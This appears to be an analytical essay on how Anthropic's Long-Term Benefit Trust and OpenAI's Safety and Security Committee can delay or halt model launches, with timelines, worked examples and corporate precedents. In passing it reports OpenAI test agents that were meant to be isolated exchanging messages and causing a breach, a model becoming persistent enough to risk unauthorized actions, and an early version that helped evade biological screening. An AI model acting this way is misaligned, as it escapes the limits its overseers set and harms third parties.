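When Anthropic went public, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who could say no if commercial pressure conflicted with the company's mission. Press accounts had disagreed about the Trust's powers. A *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the Trust could fill the board and block important decisions. Other coverage described one major formal power, electing most directors.

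Both descriptions can be accurate, because they cover different things. Electing directors is the main power attached to the Class T share. The Trust can also refuse its consent to a few specific acts:

- **Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock.** Under the September charter this required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. The right protects the Trust's own position and has nothing to do with models.
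- **Approving certain Risk Reports.** The Trust has this right only when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision.
- **Choosing outside reviewers.** The Trust's reported power here covers who examines the evidence and leaves the launch decision to others.

Approving Risk Reports is the Trust's only power that comes close to a release veto, and a single report may cover many models. The company does not need the trustees' consent for an ordinary launch. It is therefore fair to say that the Trust can "block important decisions" if this refers to Risk Reports or to the votes of directors the Trust has chosen, but the phrase would mislead readers if they took it to mean that trustees approve each new version of Claude.

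The Trust's powers remain somewhat uncertain because two of the governing documents were private when these accounts appeared. The trust agreement contains the rules for the trustees. A separate voting agreement, to which the Trust seems to be a party, might even limit how it chooses directors, as loops noted. The *Journal* article also reported that the Trust was subject to undisclosed terms. Since 2024, Delaware law has allowed a company to give a stockholder consent rights by contract, so such an agreement could in principle contain a veto that the charter lacks. But it would be odd for Anthropic to keep a veto over launches private, since it has good reason to publicize one. Such a veto would also be hard to reconcile with a release policy that requires the Trust's approval in only one situation.

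If the board removed that requirement from the policy, the trustees' main defense would be to replace the directors who voted for the change. The trustees would first need to fill their own empty seat or be sure of winning over at least one director they did not elect.

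## Bodies that can block a release directly

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a model without a vote of the company's board. It has had this authority since September 2024, and OpenAI restated it in October 2025 in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were deciding whether to oppose the company's restructuring.

### What the Committee may halt

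Under the memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee can require mitigation, meaning steps that reduce a model's risks, or stop a release altogether. This power covers AI systems as well as models, and it applies even when the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would allow the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly identical conditions.

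This goes further than a release veto because the Committee can name the safeguard it wants, such as tighter monitoring or a smaller group of users. In the earlier example, a committee that could only refuse a release wanted openness of 4 but accepted 8. With the power to require mitigation, it could have insisted on 4, though the managers could still have dropped the launch.

The memorandum also gives the Committee an "effective approval right" over the operating company's actions relating to safety and security, which could cover much more than launches. The details are in a separate, unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security". The coalition wants to know, for example, whether the Committee reviewed OpenAI's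 contract with the Pentagon.

It is also unclear whether a launch has to wait for the Committee's consent or can go ahead unless the Committee objects. The word "approval" suggests it has to wait. But the memorandum ties the right to the company's practice before the restructuring, which outsiders know little about.

Under the agreements, the operating company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security issues. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests. The same rule applies to the Committee's members when they act in that role. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, must balance the danger of a launch against the profit from it. OpenAI's rule is stricter, but it applies only once someone has recognized a decision as a safety or security issue.

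### Who sits on the Committee and what they can find out

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Committee. According to The Decoder, the other members in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the Committee that year.

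Since early September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation has added Paul Christiano to the Committee, which now has five members if nobody has left. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises a US government center that evaluates AI models, but will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Neither Kolter nor Christiano has a vote on the operating company's board.

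As chair, Kolter may attend every meeting of the operating company's board and its committees. He receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. Senior managers also brief the Committee on the safety evaluations of major models.

The memorandum also requires the company to give the Foundation free access to the research, models and employees it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Committee could presumably use this right to have engineers rerun a test it doubted.

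But using these rights takes time and staff. The members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the Foundation had no staff dedicated to AI safety research and described it as a grantmaking organization. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Committee has plenty of formal authority, but its real authority depends on evidence that managers prepare.

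Sometimes the managers themselves don't know enough. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the Hugging Face breach. Some employees had noticed as early as May that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Committee about these earlier failures. OpenAI has since said the Committee will oversee its investigation of the breach.

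### Launches the Committee has delayed

For more than a year, outsiders could not tell whether the Committee had ever used its power. Fortune (2025) quoted Kolter saying the Committee could request delays "until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter testified in May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, the Committee had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed models. Kolter said the Committee had met no pushback. The coalition could not establish when the two formal delays happened or what prompted them.

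The Committee has caused more delays by asking questions than by formally intervening. This is a sensible way for part-time members to use a veto, because managers then have to prove their case. But the company agreed to the delay each time, so nobody yet knows what would happen if managers disagreed with the Committee and wanted to launch anyway.

The best-known delays of 2026 look like management decisions. OpenAI delayed Astra over the summer and launched it on September 3. Later that month it held back an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to OpenAI researchers' concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

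Neither OpenAI's account of the Astra delay nor the Associated Press report mentions the Committee. It may have pressed for these delays in private, or managers may have acted first because they expected it to object. As of early December 2026, the Committee is not publicly known to have stopped a launch for good.

### What the veto adds to the power to appoint

The Foundation has both indirect and direct control. Its board appoints all the operating company's directors, and can remove them, through a special class of stock called Class N. One empty seat therefore can't make the Foundation lose control of a vote, as it can for Anthropic's Trust. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or create new shares that can vote on directors, which protects the Foundation's power to appoint them.

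The Foundation can replace the whole board, but a veto is still useful because under Delaware law the Foundation can't tell directors how to vote. Without the veto, it would have to persuade or replace directors who favored a launch. The veto rests on a contract with the company, so it holds whatever the directors think of the launch.

The veto is also more precise than replacing directors, which affects everything the company does and may cause a crisis, as the nonprofit's dismissal of Altman did in 2023. With the veto, the Foundation can object to one model and leave everyone in their posts. This is especially important because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so to replace the board they would have to remove themselves or close colleagues.

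The power to appoint directors also helps enforce the veto. If the chief executive ignored a decision by the Committee, the Foundation could go to court over the contract or appoint directors who would dismiss him. A committee that had a veto but no influence over anyone's job would depend much more on the company's goodwill.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

An earlier safety body, the Deployment Safety Board, was responsible for reviewing OpenAI's models before deployment but had no such control over the people launching them. OpenAI ran the board jointly with Microsoft, its partner and investor. According to testimony summarized by NeuronFeed, Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated the model.

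The witness was Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024. Musk's lawyers called her to support their claim that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed to set strong precedents and follow its safety processes reliably before the technology became more powerful.

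On this account, Microsoft bypassed the review board without anyone overruling it. Microsoft had access to the model and its own way of reaching users, so it could start the test before the board decided. A veto works only if the people who control the launch have to wait for the decision. OpenAI could have withheld the model until the review ended, or made Microsoft's access conditional on the board's consent. Choosing OpenAI's directors would not have stopped the test directly either, because those directors had no authority over Microsoft's managers.

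The present Committee's authority may have a similar gap. It covers the Foundation and its "controlled affiliates", which do not include independent partners. The Committee can stop OpenAI from giving a partner a model, but once the partner has its own copy, the Committee's influence depends on what OpenAI's contract with that partner allows.

### Release vetoes at other developers

Few companies have given anyone outside management this kind of power. In a paper covered by Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*, the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter discuss mission guardians, who are people or bodies with power inside a for-profit company to protect its purpose against investors or managers. They count only three companies that have let such guardians override investors: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not adopt the arrangement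 when they left OpenAI and founded their own AI companies.

If that count is complete, the Committee was the only mission guardian with a general release veto at a leading AI developer in 2026. The closest equivalent is the Trust's right to approve a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk. A developer could also give an outside partner a veto by contract, as OpenAI did with the Deployment Safety Board, but a count of mission guardians would not include that veto.

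### What counts as a release

The memorandum does not define "release". Putting a new model into ChatGPT is clearly a release and training one in a sealed computing environment is not, but many decisions fall between the two. The table gives the most natural reading of the Committee's two powers for four of these decisions, though the unpublished contract could change some of the answers.

| Act | Power to halt a release | Approval right over safety actions | What remains for directors |
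|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use an unreleased model | Probably doesn't apply | May apply | Everyday rules for internal use |
| Selected customers get access | Probably applies | Probably applies | How quickly to propose wider access |
| The company updates a launched model | Applies to a new model; unclear for changed safeguards | Probably applies if safeguards get weaker | Routine changes |
| The company publishes a model's weights | Applies beforehand | Applies beforehand | Protecting unpublished weights from theft |

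**Internal use.** The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, so a power to halt releases would not have covered it. On June 27 OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". They paused it after the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and resumed three days later. Resuming was a safety decision, and the Committee oversees practices in model "development" as well as deployment, so its approval right might have applied. OpenAI has not published anything confirming this.

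Internal use matters most when the danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 as its first public model at the High level for this risk. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company had been using the model internally. A model can speed up OpenAI's own research before its public launch, so a veto that begins at launch comes too late to prevent that.

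OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in stages. It first gave a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities, and planned to extend access later to more people working on cyber defense. Giving a model to selected outsiders is probably a release, since the memorandum sets no minimum number of users. It is less clear whether each new group counts as another release. If it doesn't, the Committee might approve access for a few dozen experts and have no formal say over expanding it to thousands.

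A strict rule requiring the Committee's full approval before anyone outside could use a model would cause a different problem, because the Committee needs evidence from outside testers before it can decide. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, describes such testing in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received the model on October 26, three weeks before the public launch, including a variant without biological safeguards. It found that an early version with some outer protections switched off rarely refused requests to help evade biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. A sensible rule would exempt testers who work under strict security, but not paying customers.

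**Updates.** A new model with a new name is easy to recognize as a release, even if the company presents it as an update. For example, OpenAI published the safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra as an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an addition to its report on Astra's safety tests. Changes to the safeguards around an existing model are easier to miss. When OpenAI announced Astra's safeguards, it expected them to interrupt more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted, and it planned to keep adjusting them. Each adjustment could make the product riskier without changing the model.

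The Committee can halt the release of "AI systems" as well as models. Since a system can include the filters and monitors around a model, the Committee could argue that the same model with weaker filters is a new system. It could also require OpenAI to restore a safeguard, because its power to require mitigation isn't limited to the period before launch. OpenAI can comply with such an order as long as it runs the model on its own computers.

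A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the company's help, and can often remove its safeguards. Publishing weights is clearly a release, so the Committee can stop it beforehand. Once the weights have been downloaded, neither the Committee nor a new board can get the copies back, whereas the Committee can still correct a mistake with a hosted model.

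Weights can also leave a company through theft or sale, without a release. Approval requirements don't stop theft, so only good security helps, and directors and managers have to pay for it. But the operating company needs the Foundation's approval to sell a model that counts as a material asset.

At Anthropic, all four kinds of decision ordinarily go through management and the directors, with one partial exception. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some models that it uses only internally, so if a report relies on marginal risk, the Trust's approval right could extend to internal use. In that unusual case, the Trust might have a clearer say over an unreleased model than OpenAI's Committee does.

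### Drafting a wider veto

Most of these gaps come from wording that lawyers could fix. A contract could require the Committee's consent before staff first use a highly capable model, customers get access, the company weakens a published safeguard, or a copy of the weights leaves its control. Partners could also be required to accept the same conditions. Under OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), models like Astra must already pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and the Committee could join that checkpoint.

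The more kinds of decisions a veto covers, the less time its holders have for each one. Suppose that each of five members can spare 100 hours a year. If they review ten launches, each launch gets 50 hours of their combined time. If they also review 40 decisions about internal uses, access programs and safeguard changes, each decision gets 10 hours. They would have more formal control but would probably understand each case less well. Dedicated staff would help. The contract could also limit the extra reviews to the most capable models, or let the company make small changes under a standard that the Committee has approved in advance.

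Even a body with a very wide veto can use it only when someone brings it a proposal. OpenAI has tools that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they were not running during the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. A list of acts requiring consent would have covered this omission only if it included testing a model without those monitors. The Committee could have used its power over mitigation to demand them, but only if someone had told its members that the monitors were missing. Managers have to hire people who notice missing safeguards, and the Foundation can influence that hiring mainly through the directors it appoints.

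## Speed: how quickly each form of control can reach a launch

Appointment power can influence more of a company's decisions than a release veto can, but it works more slowly because it acts through other people. Anthropic's Trust could probably replace a director in a day if it had a successor ready. But its appointments have come months apart, and trustees who learn of a dangerous model may have only days before it launches.

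### The Trust's appointments so far

| Date | Event | Trust-elected directors afterwards | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces the Trust | 0 | |
| Late May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins the board | 1 | 8 months |
| Late May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 2 | 12 months |
| February 13, 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | 3 | 8½ months |
| April 14, 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 | 2 months |
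| May 22, 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 | 5 weeks |

The table counts Liddell as the Trust's choice, as loops inferred, and the size of the board is consistent with this. Anthropic named five other directors when it announced his appointment, so he was the sixth. In April the company said that Narasimhan's arrival gave Trust-appointed directors a majority, which is true if Narasimhan was the Trust's fourth director, counting Liddell, on a board of seven.

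Some of the gaps were longer than the rules required. Under the schedule reported in 2024, the Trust could elect a second director from July of that year and a third from November. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an earlier charter that linked the Trust's full set of seats to the company raising $6 billion, and Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. Hastings joined about ten months after the Trust could fill the second seat, and Liddell about fifteen months after it could fill the third. The trustees may have been able to move faster but chosen not to because they were content with the board as it was.

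*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. The Trust filled the fourth seat in April, which gave it a majority for 38 days, until Kreps left. She presumably left because of a conflict of interest, as loops suggests. As of October 7, the seat had been empty for 138 days. The Trust also had to fill vacancies among its own trustees. Bernanke became a trustee in July and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs in October, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

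Anthropic kept launching models while the seat was empty. It introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 171 days after Kreps left, and had still not announced his replacement. Opus 5 probably came out during the vacancy too, since Mowshowitz lists it after Opus 4.7 and 4.8 among the disliked models that help explain a weak third quarter. That suggests at least three launches, and probably more.

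The Trust elected a director about once every eight months between its announcement and April 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half months after the first Astra. At ten launches a year, as in the earlier invented example, almost four would happen in 138 days. Trustees therefore can't expect to change the board in response to each launch, and need directors in place who would already be willing to stop one.

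### From a trustee's concern to a halted launch

The legal minimum time is much shorter than this record suggests. Section 228 of Delaware's corporate law lets stockholders act by signed written consent, without a meeting or advance notice, unless the charter forbids it. The signers must hold enough votes to pass the motion at a meeting where every share voted. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so under this default it could remove a director and elect another with one signed document.

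Public companies often forbid written consents, mainly to protect themselves against surprise takeovers, though many exempt classes of stock that elect their own directors. The summary of Class T rights on the cover of Anthropic's registration statement doesn't mention written consent, so whether the Trust can act that way depends on the full charter. If the charter forbids it, the Trust would need a meeting of its class. Delaware law normally requires at least ten days' notice, which the Trust could waive as the only holder entitled to it. But someone with the authority to call the meeting would still have to call it, and the Trust might have to ask the board.

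The trustees also have to agree among themselves. Zinner reports that four of the five trustee positions were filled when the company issued its final prospectus, so they could split two to two. One of the Trust's four board seats needs another approval, which could take more time.

Directors can act in writing only if all of them sign, so a disputed halt needs a board meeting. Bylaws usually allow one to be called with a day or two's notice. By default, a meeting is valid only if a majority of the full board attends, or four directors on a seven-seat board. Four Trust-elected directors could therefore meet and vote without the others, but three could not.

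The table gives rough estimates for each step. The slow figure for replacing a director comes from the Trust's record, and the others are guesses at how quickly a busy board could act.

| Step | If everything is ready | If nothing is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees learn of the problem | Same day | After the launch |
| Trustees agree and talk to directors | 1 day | 1–2 weeks |
| Trustees replace a director who won't act | 1 day | 2–12 months |
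| The new director studies the evidence | 2 days | 2–4 weeks |
| The board meets and votes | 1–2 days | 2 weeks |
| The chief executive halts the launch | Same day | Same day |

If the sitting directors agree with the trustees, the whole process can take two or three days. If the trustees have to replace a director first, it takes five or six days at best and could take most of a year. A US public company must also disclose a director's departure or appointment within four business days, so trustees who removed a director the week before a launch would probably have to explain why to the press.

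A release veto needs fewer steps. The managers deliver the evidence, and the committee reviews it and decides. This may take a few days if the evidence is complete, or several weeks if the committee asks for new tests.

The more important difference is that the model launches if trustees don't finish every step before the launch date, whereas a committee whose consent the company needs has no such deadline. A committee that can only object by a set date must also act in time, though its process is shorter than the trustees'. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could be either kind.

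### When a rival is about to launch

Managers have a stronger reason to want a short review when a competitor's model is due. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a flaw that would cause $2 billion of damage. One day of extra review has a 20% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. A second day adds 10 percentage points, a third adds 5 and a fourth 2.5. The first day is then worth

0.05 × 0.20 × $2 billion = $20 million

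in expected damage avoided, and the next three days are worth $10 million, $5 million and $2.5 million. If each day of delay costs the company $4 million, the review should last three days. If a rival's approaching launch raises that cost to $12 million, the same calculation recommends only one day.

But the company pays for the delay, while other people might bear most of the damage. A company that expected to pay for a tenth of the damage would value the first day of review at $2 million and skip it, even if it faced no rival. The $12 million also overstates the cost to society, because if customers buy the rival's model instead, the rival gains much of what the company loses.

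Managers may reply that a delay pushes customers toward the rival's more dangerous model. This is sometimes true, but a reviewer would need evidence about the rival's safeguards to accept it, since a launch date alone doesn't show how safe a model is.

Anthropic seems able to afford the direct cost of a short delay. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. Existing models would keep selling during a delay, so Anthropic would lose only part of that revenue. If it lost 5%, a ten-day delay would cost about $91 million. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its stock offering and the accompanying private sale, and that it has $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due within a year.

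The fear of falling behind may matter more than lost sales. As Mowshowitz reads the registration statement, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own. Managers who think this way could see a ten-day delay as a lasting competitive setback.

This pressure reaches a veto-holder directly, because everyone knows whose approval is missing. OpenAI's Committee has some protection because it is barred from considering stockholders' financial interests. At Anthropic the pressure falls mainly on the directors, who have no such protection. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the Trust as a counterweight to this pressure, but the Trust can help in the last week before a launch only if the trustees chose patient directors long before.

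### A borderline result ten days before launch

Suppose a test gives a worrying result ten days before a planned launch. With the model's help, untrained people did better than expected at planning a biological attack, but not clearly well enough to cross the company's threshold. A laboratory study could settle the question in three weeks. At either company, the fastest response would be for the chief executive to postpone the launch that day, but in this example he wants to go ahead.

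At Anthropic, managers spend two days checking the result, and the trustees hear of it in a briefing eight days before the launch. The Risk Report doesn't rely on marginal risk, so the company doesn't need the Trust's consent. The trustees take two days to read the evidence and agree that they are worried. They speak to the directors, who call a board meeting for two days later. If the Trust has filled all four of its seats and all four directors vote to wait, the board postpones the launch four days before it was due.

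If one of the four refuses and the other three directors support the launch, the motion fails. The trustees can remove the director who refused the next day and elect a candidate they have already vetted. The new director spends two days on the evidence, and the board meets again the day before the launch. Without a ready candidate, the trustees run out of time. If a seat is empty and the other directors don't help, the trustees lose the first vote and have to find a fourth director in the same few days.

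A great deal depends on when the trustees hear of the result. If they had heard with four days left, the board could have voted on launch day, but there would have been no time to replace anyone. The policy doesn't guarantee the trustees even four days' warning.

Directors also have to overrule the chief executive because of a test that may turn out to mean nothing. A motion to wait three weeks for the laboratory study would probably win more votes than a motion to cancel the launch, and would be easier to defend to stockholders.

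At OpenAI, managers deliver the same result to the Committee with eight days left. Its five members each spend ten hours reviewing it over the next five days, for the same 50 combined hours as in the earlier example. With three days left, they require either the laboratory study or stricter biological filters and a repeat of the test. This delays the launch without a vote by the company's board.

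If the managers need the Committee's consent to launch, sending the evidence late only delays the launch. If the Committee can only object, and must do so by a deadline, late evidence helps the managers, and the members' best defense is to object to every incomplete file.

The Committee also needs less agreement to stop a launch. If its five members decide by majority and each independently objects to a dangerous launch with probability 0.8, they stop it 94% of the time. The figure was 41% in the earlier example, where all four Trust-elected directors had to agree. Both figures would be lower for a borderline result, because each person would be less likely to object.

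### Once a model is already public

A power that covers only launches can't affect a model that has already launched, though it can still be used against the next version. Directors can order the company to withdraw a model at any time, so trustees can still act through them after a launch. OpenAI's Committee could probably use its power over mitigation to demand a new filter within days, while the Trust would first need a board vote.

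Managers are likely to act before either the board or the Trust. In June 2026 Anthropic briefly took its Mythos and Fable models offline after a dispute with the Trump administration over cybersecurity, according to 杨's report on Bernanke's appointment, *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*. The report does not mention any role for the board or the Trust in the withdrawal. One of the Trust's four seats was empty at the time, but this evidently didn't prevent a quick withdrawal.

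Visible harm makes directors quicker to persuade. Those who hesitated over an uncertain test may need only one meeting to decide once they have seen evidence of real misuse. But if nobody acts after launch, the model stays available, whereas a rule requiring consent before launch would have kept it unreleased. Customers may also have built products on the model, so withdrawing it would be more disruptive than postponing it would have been.

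Harm that builds slowly is harder for both bodies to detect. If misuse appears only as a gradual rise in suspicious requests, the company's own monitoring staff will see it first. The Committee and the directors can act quickly once they have the staff's figures, but trustees who learn of the trend in a regular briefing may be weeks behind.

### Making appointment power faster

One remedy is to give the Trust a right to notice and a waiting period before a launch. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic does not owe it any such period now. A new rule could require the company to send the safety evidence to the trustees 14 days before launching a highly capable model, and to restart the 14 days if it changes the model substantially. That would leave time for the fast version of every step above, including one replacement, with about a week to spare.

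US merger law similarly requires companies planning a large merger to notify the antitrust agencies and usually wait 30 days, and a request for more information extends the wait. Trustees with the same right could stop managers from letting the waiting period expire without providing complete information. An extendable waiting period would be a limited transaction-level decision right, because trustees could delay a launch but not forbid it.

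The waiting period need not add 14 days to every launch, because the company can continue final tests and commercial preparations during it. The delay would be longer if a late fix restarted the waiting period. The company could exempt urgent safety fixes, but the exemption should cover only changes that make a model safer, or managers would have a reason to describe ordinary updates as urgent.

A stronger remedy is to require approval from a majority of the Trust-elected directors before a major launch. Delaware law lets a charter require more than a simple majority for specified decisions and give some directors more voting power than others. According to loops, earlier versions of Anthropic's charter similarly required certain matters to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred stockholders. A new clause could give Trust-elected directors a special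 role in launch decisions.

This would reverse what happens when directors disagree or fail to meet. Managers would need approval from most Trust-elected directors to launch, whereas now a launch they approve goes ahead unless a board majority stops it. The table compares the two rules, assuming that the other three directors support every launch and that each Trust-elected director independently objects to a dangerous launch with probability 0.8 and to a good one with probability 0.1. If a Trust-elected seat is empty, "most" means two of the remaining three Trust-elected directors.

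| | Dangerous launch stopped, all four seats filled | Dangerous launch stopped, one seat empty | Good launch stopped, all four seats filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectors need a board majority | 41% | 0% | Under 1% |
| Launch needs most Trust-elected directors | 97% | 90% | 5% |

The new rule stops far more of the dangerous launches than the present rule and almost removes the harm from a vacancy, but it also delays about one good launch in twenty. If the Trust-elected directors always voted alike, both rules would stop 80% of dangerous launches with a full board, but with an empty seat the new rule would still stop 80% and the present rule would stop none.

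The rule would give Anthropic many of the advantages of a release veto, including the power to delay a launch. It would also share one weakness with a veto, which is that the directors would depend on managers for evidence. Unlike OpenAI's Committee, the directors would also have to weigh lost profits.

The easiest remedy is a standing list of vetted candidates. Most of the time spent filling a seat goes into finding someone suitable, checking for conflicts of interest and persuading them to serve. The trustees could do this for three or four people before they need anyone and repeat the checks every few months. They could also seek the additional approval that one seat requires. With such a list, they might have filled Kreps's seat in a week or two.

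Delaware law also lets a stockholder sign a written consent that takes effect when a specified event occurs, as long as that is within 60 days. If the charter permits written consents, the trustees could use one to have a successor take over as soon as a director resigned. They would have to renew the consent regularly, and the company would need evidence of the arrangement.

Candidates on the list still can't promise their votes. They will also know less than the people they replace, and two days of reading may not be enough to understand a difficult biological test. The company could let candidates study its safety methods in advance under a confidentiality agreement, so only the latest results would be new to them.

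The list of successors might speed up decisions even if the trustees never used it to remove anyone. A director who knows a successor is ready has more reason to take the trustees' worries seriously the first time they raise them. The trustees can also draw up the list on their own, but a waiting period or special vote would require the company to change its policy or charter.

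## What happened when mission guardians used their power

A list of successors or a waiting period would help Anthropic's trustees act, but using power can backfire. The Trust has never openly fought Anthropic's managers, and the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee says the committee's delays met no pushback. The best evidence about open conflict therefore comes from three other cases, including one at OpenAI under an earlier structure.

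| Case | Power used | Reaction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's, July 2021 | Independent directors ended a license to sell ice cream in Israel | Unilever, the owner, objected, and US states sold its securities | Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights in June 2022 |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Directors dismissed the chief executive | About 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave | He returned after five days, and most of the directors left |
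| Novo Nordisk, October–November 2025 | The controlling foundation forced out seven directors | Some investors protested | The foundation's candidates took over within 24 days |

### Ben & Jerry's and the Israeli license

In 2000, the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker known for its progressive politics, and agreed to protect the ice cream maker's social mission as part of the deal. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the terms. Unilever became the only stockholder and appointed the chief executive, who ran the business. Independent directors held nine of the eleven board seats. They elected their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them.

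The board had primary responsibility for the social mission. It could also stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in a way that most directors reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's integrity. This power over individual transactions was much like a release veto, but the directors could not choose the chief executive.

For two decades the directors and Unilever kept their disputes private. In July 2020, the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. On July 19, 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli license when it ran out at the end of 2022. The licensee, Avi Zinger, could not stop selling only in the West Bank, because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers based on location. The chief executive added a line to the announcement saying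 that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board told NBC that this did not reflect its position.

At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, under laws against boycotting Israel. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever's stock. Zinger sued, some Unilever investors brought a class action, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation.

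In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger, whose contract was about to end, by giving him permanent rights to run the ice cream business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks. The independent directors sued Unilever in July, after the sale had closed. They settled that December in return for payments to human rights groups and purchases from Palestinian almond farmers, then sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement and censoring them. Unilever denied censoring them.

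Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.

On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed most of the second lawsuit. The judge found that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). They may still challenge the new eligibility rules. Five days later, the company named three new independent directors and said it planned to replace its charitable foundation (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Ben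 Cohen, a co-founder, called the appointments improper, but a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement.

The directors had some authority over the trademark, but Unilever controlled the managers and the assets. It could complete a sale the directors opposed, leaving them to challenge it in court. OpenAI's Committee is in a stronger position because the Foundation behind it can replace the directors of the company the Committee oversees.

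### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fully controlled the operating company, and investors had no legal way to overrule it. The board had six members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman. On November 17 the other four dismissed Altman, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fried and Reiter conclude from press reports that the directors also worried that he was commercializing products too quickly. The directors had reportedly learned of ChatGPT's launch only after it happened.

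The directors used their power over personnel themselves, without trustees or a separate committee. Their decision took effect at once but lasted less than a week:

- **November 17:** Microsoft, which owned 49% of the operating company, heard the news minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned.
- **November 19:** The board stood by its decision and named its second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft said it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.
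- **November 20:** About 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed him, also signed.
- **November 22:** The board gave in. Altman came back as chief executive, and only one of the four directors, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

During the crisis, OpenAI's strategy chief told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. The reply may have been legally correct, but it gave employees little reason to stay.

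The staff could overrule the board because much of OpenAI's value lay in their skills, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. A release veto would probably have provoked less resistance, but it would not have settled this dispute, which was about whether the directors could trust Altman. The directors also could not have used a veto on ChatGPT if nobody told them about the launch in advance.

### Novo Nordisk's new board

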